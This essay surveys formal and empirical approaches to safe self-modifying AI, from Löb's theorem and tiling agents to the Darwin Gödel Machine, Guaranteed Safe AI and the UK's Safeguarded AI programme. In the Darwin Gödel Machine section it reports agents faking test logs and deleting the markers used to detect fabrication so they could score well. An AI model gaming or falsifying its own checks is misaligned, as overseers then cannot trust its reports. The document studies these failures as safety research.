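Even doubling the speed of the proof searcher is harder to justify than it looks. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are improvements. Later versions of the machine will make a change only after proving from the axioms that it is worthwhile. To conclude from this that the change will be worthwhile, the machine has to assume that whatever the axioms prove is true. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, explains why an agent cannot in general prove this assumption from its own axioms.

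The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a theory that can reason about its own proofs, and let $\Box\varphi$ stand for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

Anyone who trusts $T$ will accept $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$. But $T$ can prove this implication only for statements that it already proves. This follows from Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$, and let $T'$ be $T$ with the extra axiom that $\varphi$ is false.

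1. In $T'$, $\varphi$ is false, so $T'$ proves that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$.
2. If $T'$ were inconsistent, then $T$ would prove $\varphi$, because assuming the opposite would lead to a contradiction. $T'$ can carry out this argument too. Together with step 1, it gives a proof in $T'$ that $T'$ is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, $T'$ must then be inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

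### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Suppose agent A may build a successor B only if $T$ proves that B will do no harm. B takes an action $b$ only after finding a proof in $T$ that $b$ is harmless. Let $H(b)$ mean "if B takes action $b$, no harm follows". A doesn't know which actions B will consider, so it tries to prove $H(b)$ for every $b$.

1. From B's rule, A can prove that if B takes action $b$, then $\Box H(b)$.
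2. To conclude that no harm follows, A also needs $\Box H(b) \Rightarrow H(b)$.
3. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only if it already proves $H(b)$.

Before building B, A would therefore have to prove that each of B's possible actions is harmless, including reckless actions that B would never take. B's policy of acting only on proofs does not make this easier.

The corridor robot shows what would go wrong if A could do better. Suppose its successor B receives requests while at the charger. B checks every proof in $T$ of up to a million lines. If one of them shows that carrying out the request is harmless, B carries it out. Otherwise, B stays where it is. Somebody asks B to drive away from the charger until its battery is empty. If $T$ proves only true statements, B finds no proof that this is harmless, so it stays at the charger and is safe.

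Suppose A had a 900,000-line proof in $T$ that B never does harm, whatever the request. A few more lines would then prove that no harm follows if B carries out this particular request. B would find that proof, drive off and run flat, and $T$ would have proved something false. So if $T$ proves only true statements, A's proof cannot exist.

A can still approve a successor if it doesn't have to rely on the truth of proofs that the successor will find later. If B moves outward only when $b \geq d+2$, where $b$ is now its charge, the four-case proof shows that B never runs out of charge away from the charger. A can easily carry out this proof in $T$.

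### Theories that run out, and two alternatives

The simplest solution is to give A a stronger theory than B. Let $T_1$ be $T$ with the extra axiom that every statement $H(b)$ that $T$ proves is true. Step 2 was missing this axiom, so an agent that uses $T_1$ can approve a successor that uses $T$. In the same way, an agent with $T_2$ can approve one with $T_1$, and so on. But each successor can prove less than the agent that built it, and the sequence ends at $T$. An agent that started with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ and replaced itself once a second would reach $T$ in under twelve days.

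*Parametric polymorphism* avoids this countdown by replacing the number with a symbol, $\kappa$, for an unspecified whole number. Every generation uses the same theory, $T_\kappa$, which has an extra axiom that if $\kappa > 0$, then anything $T_\kappa$ proves about $\kappa$ is true of $\kappa - 1$. Suppose an agent may act only if $T_\kappa$ proves that no harm will follow in the next $\kappa$ steps. B will act only on such a proof, so A can conclude that B will do no harm for $\kappa - 1$ steps. Together with A's own step, this covers the $\kappa$ steps that A's rule requires.

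This method does not suit every goal. The theorems of $T_\kappa$ have to hold for every value of $\kappa$, including 0, so $T_\kappa$ cannot prove that the robot will get home within $\kappa$ steps unless the robot is already there. An agent also has to weaken every result it takes from another machine with the same theory by replacing $\kappa$ with $\kappa - 1$.

*Probabilistic reflection* replaces proof with degrees of belief. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly.

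The margin prevents a paradox. Consider the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent knew its exact probability for this sentence, no value would be consistent. It would know the sentence was true if the value was below one half, and so should assign 1, but it would know the sentence was false if the value was one half or more, and so should assign 0. With a margin, the agent can assign one half and remain unsure whether the exact value is slightly lower.

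However, Demski and colleagues point out that no computer could feasibly carry out this scheme. Small margins of error can also add up over many generations. If each approval allows a one-in-a-million chance of error, there may be no guarantee left after a million approvals.

### Reflection in a proof assistant

Most of this work consists of arguments on paper. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented one part of it in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). They described a copy of HOL inside HOL and derived the principle that if the copy proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true.

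Löb's theorem does not forbid this because Fallenstein and Kumar added the assumption that a *large cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove there is one. The assumption let them construct a model of the inner HOL, which is a collection of objects in which everything the inner HOL proves is true. They then had to show that $\varphi$ means the same inside the model as outside. The outer theory is stronger than the inner one, so this is one step down the ladder of theories. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, they could extend the principle to *model polymorphism*, a technique that lets the model vary with a parameter.

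The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein worked, reported in *New paper* (2015) that the implementation ran into difficulties that had not been obvious from the theory. The most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one statement cover many types of object. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to build toy models of agents in HOL next. Their 2015 result was about trusting proofs, so it did not yet show that any agent could safely build another.

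### Does a finite world remove the obstacle?

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers can avoid the problems of infinite sets by defining AI systems with finite sets, which are adequate for a finite universe. On this view, an agent needs only a theory of its finite world, and we can know that such a theory is consistent because we could in principle check it case by case. Schmidhuber likewise considers the infinite domains in Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events.

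A finite world makes approval possible in principle, because A could examine everything B might do. But even a small computer has far too many possible states for that, so A needs a short general proof. The example of the reckless request rules out any proof of B's safety that B could itself find and extend by a few lines, even when the world, the list of requests and the length of the proofs are all finite.

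A may still have a proof too long for B to find. But if A can use proofs of up to a million lines and B can use proofs of up to two million, B can find any proof A could have used to approve it. A therefore cannot approve B, which seriously limits a system that is meant to have more capable successors. Knowing that $T$ is consistent helps A only if A can add this as an axiom, which again gives A a stronger theory than B.

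Hibbard discusses how difficult it is to prove ethical properties and proposes estimating and minimizing the probability of failure instead.

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

According to *Tiling Agents*, researchers say an agent is *tiling* itself if it makes similar or slightly better versions of itself that do the same in turn. Demski and colleagues study tiling without requiring proofs. In their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self.

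Demski and colleagues' agents use *updateless decision theory*, which means that in each situation they take the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. One version chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. Any plan with self-modifications can then be matched by an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without them, so the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. But a real agent cannot work out a complete plan in advance, and this theorem does not show how it could trust decisions it has not yet worked out.

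The other version decides one situation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate its choices. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent twice chooses between a green and a red button, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability 0.9, then red is worth $4.50 on average and green only $1. It therefore chooses red, even though choosing green both times would pay more. Such an agent could benefit from modifying itself.

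To prove that this version has no reason to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such failures do not occur, that each modification changes only one response, and that modifications cannot trigger further ones. The agent must also be able to estimate the value of its best future choice without knowing what that choice will be, and must not underestimate it. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present their results as sketches and say tiling theorems are far from giving significant practical advice. Even a fully realistic theorem of this kind would not show that an agent is safe, because an agent with harmful goals would also have no reason to change them.

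### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement of proof. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system will help. Even an extra tool for running tests may not help a coding agent, because the tool's effect depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

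Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it. At first it has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few working descendants.
2. The chosen agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
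3. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent with a middling score can stay in the archive because it may lead to a better one later. The language model does not change, and neither do the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in Python, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Both gains were smaller when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, and when they kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

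When many agents are tested, the best score is partly luck. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 20 per cent and each attempted 200 tasks, the best would probably score about 27 per cent. This is far below the 50 per cent reached on SWE-bench, so most of that gain is probably real. But a higher score does not show that an agent is safe, or even that it is better at tasks unlike those in the test.

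Sakana AI, the company where some of the researchers worked, also described failures. One agent produced a log falsely showing that it had run some tests. When the researchers used the system to reduce such fabrications, one version removed the markers they were using to detect them, and so got a good score without solving the problem. The agents could edit code that the measurement depended on, and a system that accepts any change with a higher score will also accept a change that spoils the measurement.

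Later systems still use tests instead of proofs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent together with all its descendants. This method is closer to Schmidhuber's idea, because his target theorem also accounts for the later rewrites that a change makes possible.

### Statistical guarantees and fixed checks

Tests can support a guarantee about a long series of rewrites if the system limits the total risk of error. Suppose the risk of ever accepting a change that does not improve the average score must stay below 5 per cent. The system can allow the $k$-th decision a risk of

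$$\delta_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)},$$

because these risks add up to at most 0.05, however many decisions there are. If each task gives a score between 0 and 1, and the old and new versions both attempt the same $n$ fresh, independent tasks, a standard bound says that a measured gain of $g$ is enough when

$$n \geq \frac{2\ln(1/\delta_k)}{g^2}.$$

Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes about 3,000 tasks for the first decision, 9,400 for the 80th and 24,500 for the millionth. The number of tasks grows slowly, and there is no limited sequence of theories to use up. But each decision needs tasks that were not used to develop the new version, and the guarantee covers only the average score on tasks of the same kind. The new version could score higher on average and still cause a rare disaster that the old one would have avoided.

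For dangers of this kind, an engineer can combine tests with proof. The tests show whether a change is useful, and a fixed verifier accepts the new version only with a proof of some narrower property, such as that the new version never changes files outside its own folder. If every change must pass this verifier, every version has the property, by induction over the rewrites. Löb's theorem causes no difficulty because people judged the verifier trustworthy at the start, so no version has to prove that it is.

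This works only while the system cannot modify the verifier. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. If that procedure includes the verifier, somebody has to decide whether to trust each new verifier, and a system that tries to prove the new one trustworthy runs into the same obstacle again.

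## Proposals to prove advanced AI safe against a model of the world

To check that an AI system never changes files outside its own folder, an engineer only needs a description of the computer. Most of the harm people fear from advanced AI would happen outside the computer, to patients, power supplies or whole populations. A proof about such harm also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building world models for powerful AI systems and proving safety against them. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

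### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

- The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what could happen next.
- The safety specification $\psi$ gives a value between 0 and 1 to every combination of a world model and a policy $\pi$, which is the system's rule for choosing actions. The value could be the probability that nobody gets hurt.
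- The verifier calculates this value or proves a limit on it.

The system qualifies if the value is acceptable, for example if

$$\psi(\pi, m) \geq 0.9999.$$

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally after public deliberation.

The world model can return a set of probability distributions, which lets it represent both chance and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A fair coin lands heads with probability one half. If somebody may have bent the coin, the model can include every bias it might have, and the verifier then has to prove the property for each of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. A model of a pedestrian at the kerb could allow both waiting and stepping out, without estimating which is more likely.

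The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier can check the system's outputs instead, such as a design for a heating controller. People then use only the designs that pass.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | judgement of a group of people | improvised tests |
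| 2 | learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for a few simple properties | randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics | logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | automatic search for failures |
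| 5 | none needed, because the property holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | the same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | also shows how much it has not yet covered |
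| 9 | | | proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough to read |

The scales are separate, so level 4 in one column is not equivalent to level 4 in another. A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or higher. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave, is at level 4. One system can also mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

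Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to write much of any model of human users or a whole economy, perhaps as a program that experts can read. They think the main difficulty with such a program would be making its predictions accurate.

### Is proof the only path?

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems*, that the only guaranteed way to control AI systems more capable than people is to build them to provably meet human requirements. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

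In one plan, software carries a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware does not run software without one. In its example, terrorists want to use AI to create and spread a virus. The AI system that designs molecules would not produce the virus without a proof that it is safe for humans. The chips would not run an uncertified AI program, the DNA synthesiser would not operate, and the drones would not fly.

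Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the deployed software to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into code with proofs. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, a network had learned to add numbers, and an automated tool produced Python code that did the same. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

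Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is more cautious. It accepts a limit on the probability of harm where no proof of perfect safety is available, and it allows the deployed system to be a neural network. It also acknowledges that there may be other ways to get a guarantee, such as extracting a readable policy from a network and proving that policy safe.

The claim that only proof can guarantee safety is easy to defend if a guarantee means a proof, but then it does not follow that systems without a proof are unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI will very likely find a vulnerability. However, some safe programs have no proof in a given theory, and nobody has yet found a proof for many others. An AI system might also be able to pass off a false theorem as proven, since people working with AI got Lean's kernel to accept false proofs in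 2026.

### A battery on an island

A small power grid shows what such a guarantee could look like. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann points out that the network that controls a real grid may be too complicated for a direct proof. Ammann suggests using a *certificate*, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is much easier to check, and whose existence implies that the property holds.

Suppose an island gets its power from wind turbines, a generator and a battery that holds ten units of energy. Every hour, a trained network sets how hard the generator runs. If the battery runs empty, the lights go out. The world model describes how the weather, demand and the generator affect the battery. For simplicity, assume that the battery gains one unit, loses one unit or stays the same each hour.

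A network verifier first has to use this model to prove that the network's choices keep the probability of losing a unit at 10 per cent or less, and the probability of gaining one at 40 per cent or more unless the battery is full. Both limits have to hold for all weather and demand that the model allows.

The certificate is the function $V(k) = 4^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of units in the battery. It equals 1 when the battery is empty and about one millionth when it is full. Losing a unit makes $V$ four times as large, and gaining one divides it by four. If the battery is neither full nor empty, the average value of $V$ an hour later is therefore at most

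$$0.1 \times 4V + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}V + 0.5 \times V = V.$$

If the battery is full, the average is at most $0.1 \times 4V + 0.9V = 1.3V$. The average can therefore rise only during hours that start with a full battery, and each time by at most $0.3 \times 4^{-10}$. Suppose the battery starts full, and let $V$ stay at 1 after a blackout. Since $V$ is never negative, the probability of a blackout cannot exceed the average of $V$. For the 8,760 hours of a year, this gives

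$$P(\text{blackout within a year}) \leq 4^{-10}(1 + 0.3 \times 8{,}760) \approx 0.0025,$$

or about one in 400. For a real grid, the certificate might be a second trained network, and a verifier would have to check the inequalities over all of the grid's states.

### If the model is wrong

Suppose a new fish factory raises demand on the island, so that the battery loses a unit in 20 per cent of hours and still gains a unit in 40 per cent. The proof about the model remains valid, but the real probability of a blackout within a year is now above one half.

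Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup if the observations do not fit the model. Under the old model, the battery loses a unit at most about 17 times a week on average. With the factory, the average is about 34, so a monitor that counts losses could detect the change after a week and switch to a simple controller that runs the generator at full power. The probability of a blackout during that first week is under 2 per cent. But the monitor can't help if a storm cuts the cable to the battery, an event the model doesn't include, because the supply may fail within the hour.

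Dalrymple and colleagues would also allow for errors in the model when they state the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ steps, a property proved for the model holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an error rate of one in 100,000 per hour, this is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{8{,}760} \approx 0.916$$

over a year. The guaranteed probability of avoiding a blackout then falls from 99.75 per cent to about 91 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the model rather than the controller. The value of $\varepsilon$ is itself an estimate. The engineer has to base it on past records, which may include few severe storms.

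### A general assistant among people

Several parts of this proof have no counterpart for a general assistant that answers questions from millions of people. The grid model describes the grid's state with a few measurable quantities, such as the battery's charge. A model for the assistant would have to describe what each user believes and how an answer would change their actions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a specification such as "never give harmful advice" would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the user's situation.

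The specification would also need a definition of harm. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose somebody asks an AI assistant how to treat a burn, and outcomes are scored from 0 to 1. The assistant's answer leads to an outcome of 0.7, while a better answer would have led to 0.9. The answer did no harm if the default is what happens without any advice, say 0.6, but it was harmful if the default is what a nurse on the telephone would have achieved, say 0.8. Somebody has to choose the default and score the outcomes for every kind of question. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that using the definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

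Another possible requirement is that an AI assistant never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to determine what a neural network believes. The requirement could instead use something measurable in place of harm, such as the number of complaints. But a system that aims for few complaints may learn to tell people what they want to hear.

A backup is also less useful for the assistant than for the grid. The grid can switch to its generator, but the assistant's backup is to refuse to answer, which cannot take back advice that somebody has already read. A monitor may never observe the harm, which can occur months later in somebody's home.

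### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt in these sources to put these ideas into practice. It is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. He is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it.

According to Ammann, the original plan from early 2024 was for the programme to show that advanced AI can do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would let an output through only after verification.

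The first stage was mostly theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, whose teams had to define languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams across the UK were working on applications. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

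ARIA had set aside £18 million for a new organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, but cancelled the plan in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought they would soon have many of the required abilities without the programme's help. ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs.

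ARIA also dropped the planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and transport. These projects were meant to show a safer alternative to letting people use powerful AI directly through a chat interface. ARIA says AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

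Its first target is cybersecurity. In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million for verified security software. Each team has six weeks to build a component and prove its security properties, then an independent red team spends a week trying to break it. ARIA wants these attacks because a proof's specification, list of threats or assumptions may be wrong. By autumn 2026 it was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

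Energy grids and medical devices are still listed as later applications. Ammann describes controllers with a monitor, a backup and a proof about the whole combination, but as a goal rather than a result. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the toolkit. But the programme no longer depends on a gatekeeper for all powerful AI systems, which was the part of the plan closest to a universal guarantee.

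### Missing biology and tampered hardware

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, he thinks it would be very difficult to measure the starting conditions well enough for a strong guarantee. A program can prove from a drug molecule's formula that it contains no chlorine, but proving the drug harmless would require a model of everything the molecule might do in the body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

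Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include uncertainty and does not have to be complete. They give the example of bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, a rate that fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers understood the theory better. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold without modelling every atom in the steel. This is a good answer when a few measurable quantities decide the outcome, as they do for a bridge or a battery, but nobody has found a similarly short list of quantities for the effect of a new molecule on the human body.

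They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But a proof of safety requires a model that covers every way the system could cause harm, whereas the system can carry out a dangerous plan by knowing about only one. The system's own model might also be as unreadable as the rest of the network.

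Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because outsiders can then examine them. But some evidence needs fewer assumptions. A clinical trial, for example, tests a drug on real people, so its results reflect even the biology that nobody understands, although it can't show that the drug is safe for everyone.

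Physical tampering is a problem even for the simplest programs. Tegmark and Omohundro describe hardware that is physically incapable of breaking its rules, but attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting their hardware's physical properties, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. In one well-known attack, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that bits change in the neighbouring part. The proposed remedy is to build systems from simple components with proofs based on physics, and to have devices erase their secret keys when tampered with. Such a proof covers only the kinds of tampering in its physical model, so attackers will look for other kinds.

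ARIA's cybersecurity call excludes physical attacks and attacks that trick people, exploit incorrect settings or compromise suppliers. It cites estimates that the remaining attacks, which work only by sending data to a system, account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Perfect proofs about the software would therefore not prevent most of that cost.

### Models too cautious to allow anything

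A world model that allows too much, like the traffic model that lets other cars do anything, will make the verifier reject useful actions. If the island's model allows a storm to cut the cable in any hour, with no limit on how likely this is, no controller will pass. Similarly, if a model of people allows every possible reaction, the assistant cannot tell someone when the next train leaves, because that person might run for it and fall down the stairs.

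One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. The commenter also considers runtime monitoring pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model fits the world, and the monitor checks whether it still does.

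Martinez Suñe, who now works on the ARIA programme, replies to Dickson that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow some probability of harm. This solves the storm problem if records support a limit on how often storms occur, such as one in 100,000 hours, because the verifier can include that limit and prove a weaker but still useful guarantee. The train problem remains, because nobody has comparable limits for how people will react to any sentence an assistant might write.

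### Settling for narrow claims

Defenders can avoid much of this criticism by making smaller claims. Dalrymple and colleagues list several goals they consider achievable soon, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and an AI chip that stops working after a set time. For the synthesiser, one could prove that it rejects every order containing a sequence from a fixed list. This proof needs no biology, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

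There is good evidence that such claims are worth proving. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter that carries a crew. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

According to the reply to the critics, as quoted by a commenter, the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, so that talking to them directly may no longer be safe. People would instead give such a system a formal task, such as designing a grid controller, and use only results that pass the verifier. The commenter asks what share of economically valuable work this would cover. The restriction removes the need to model how users react to what the system says, but it rules out a general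 assistant.

This approach also works only if people accept the restriction. An unrestricted assistant can do more for customers, and Hatfield-Dodds expects that verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. In his talk, Tegmark proposes to solve this with a law banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, as the law already does for the sale of medicines. No proof can establish that governments will pass such a law or that developers will obey it.

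The narrower programme still depends partly on other ways of making AI safe. Nobody has to trust the AI agents that write its proofs, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. Ammann also lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
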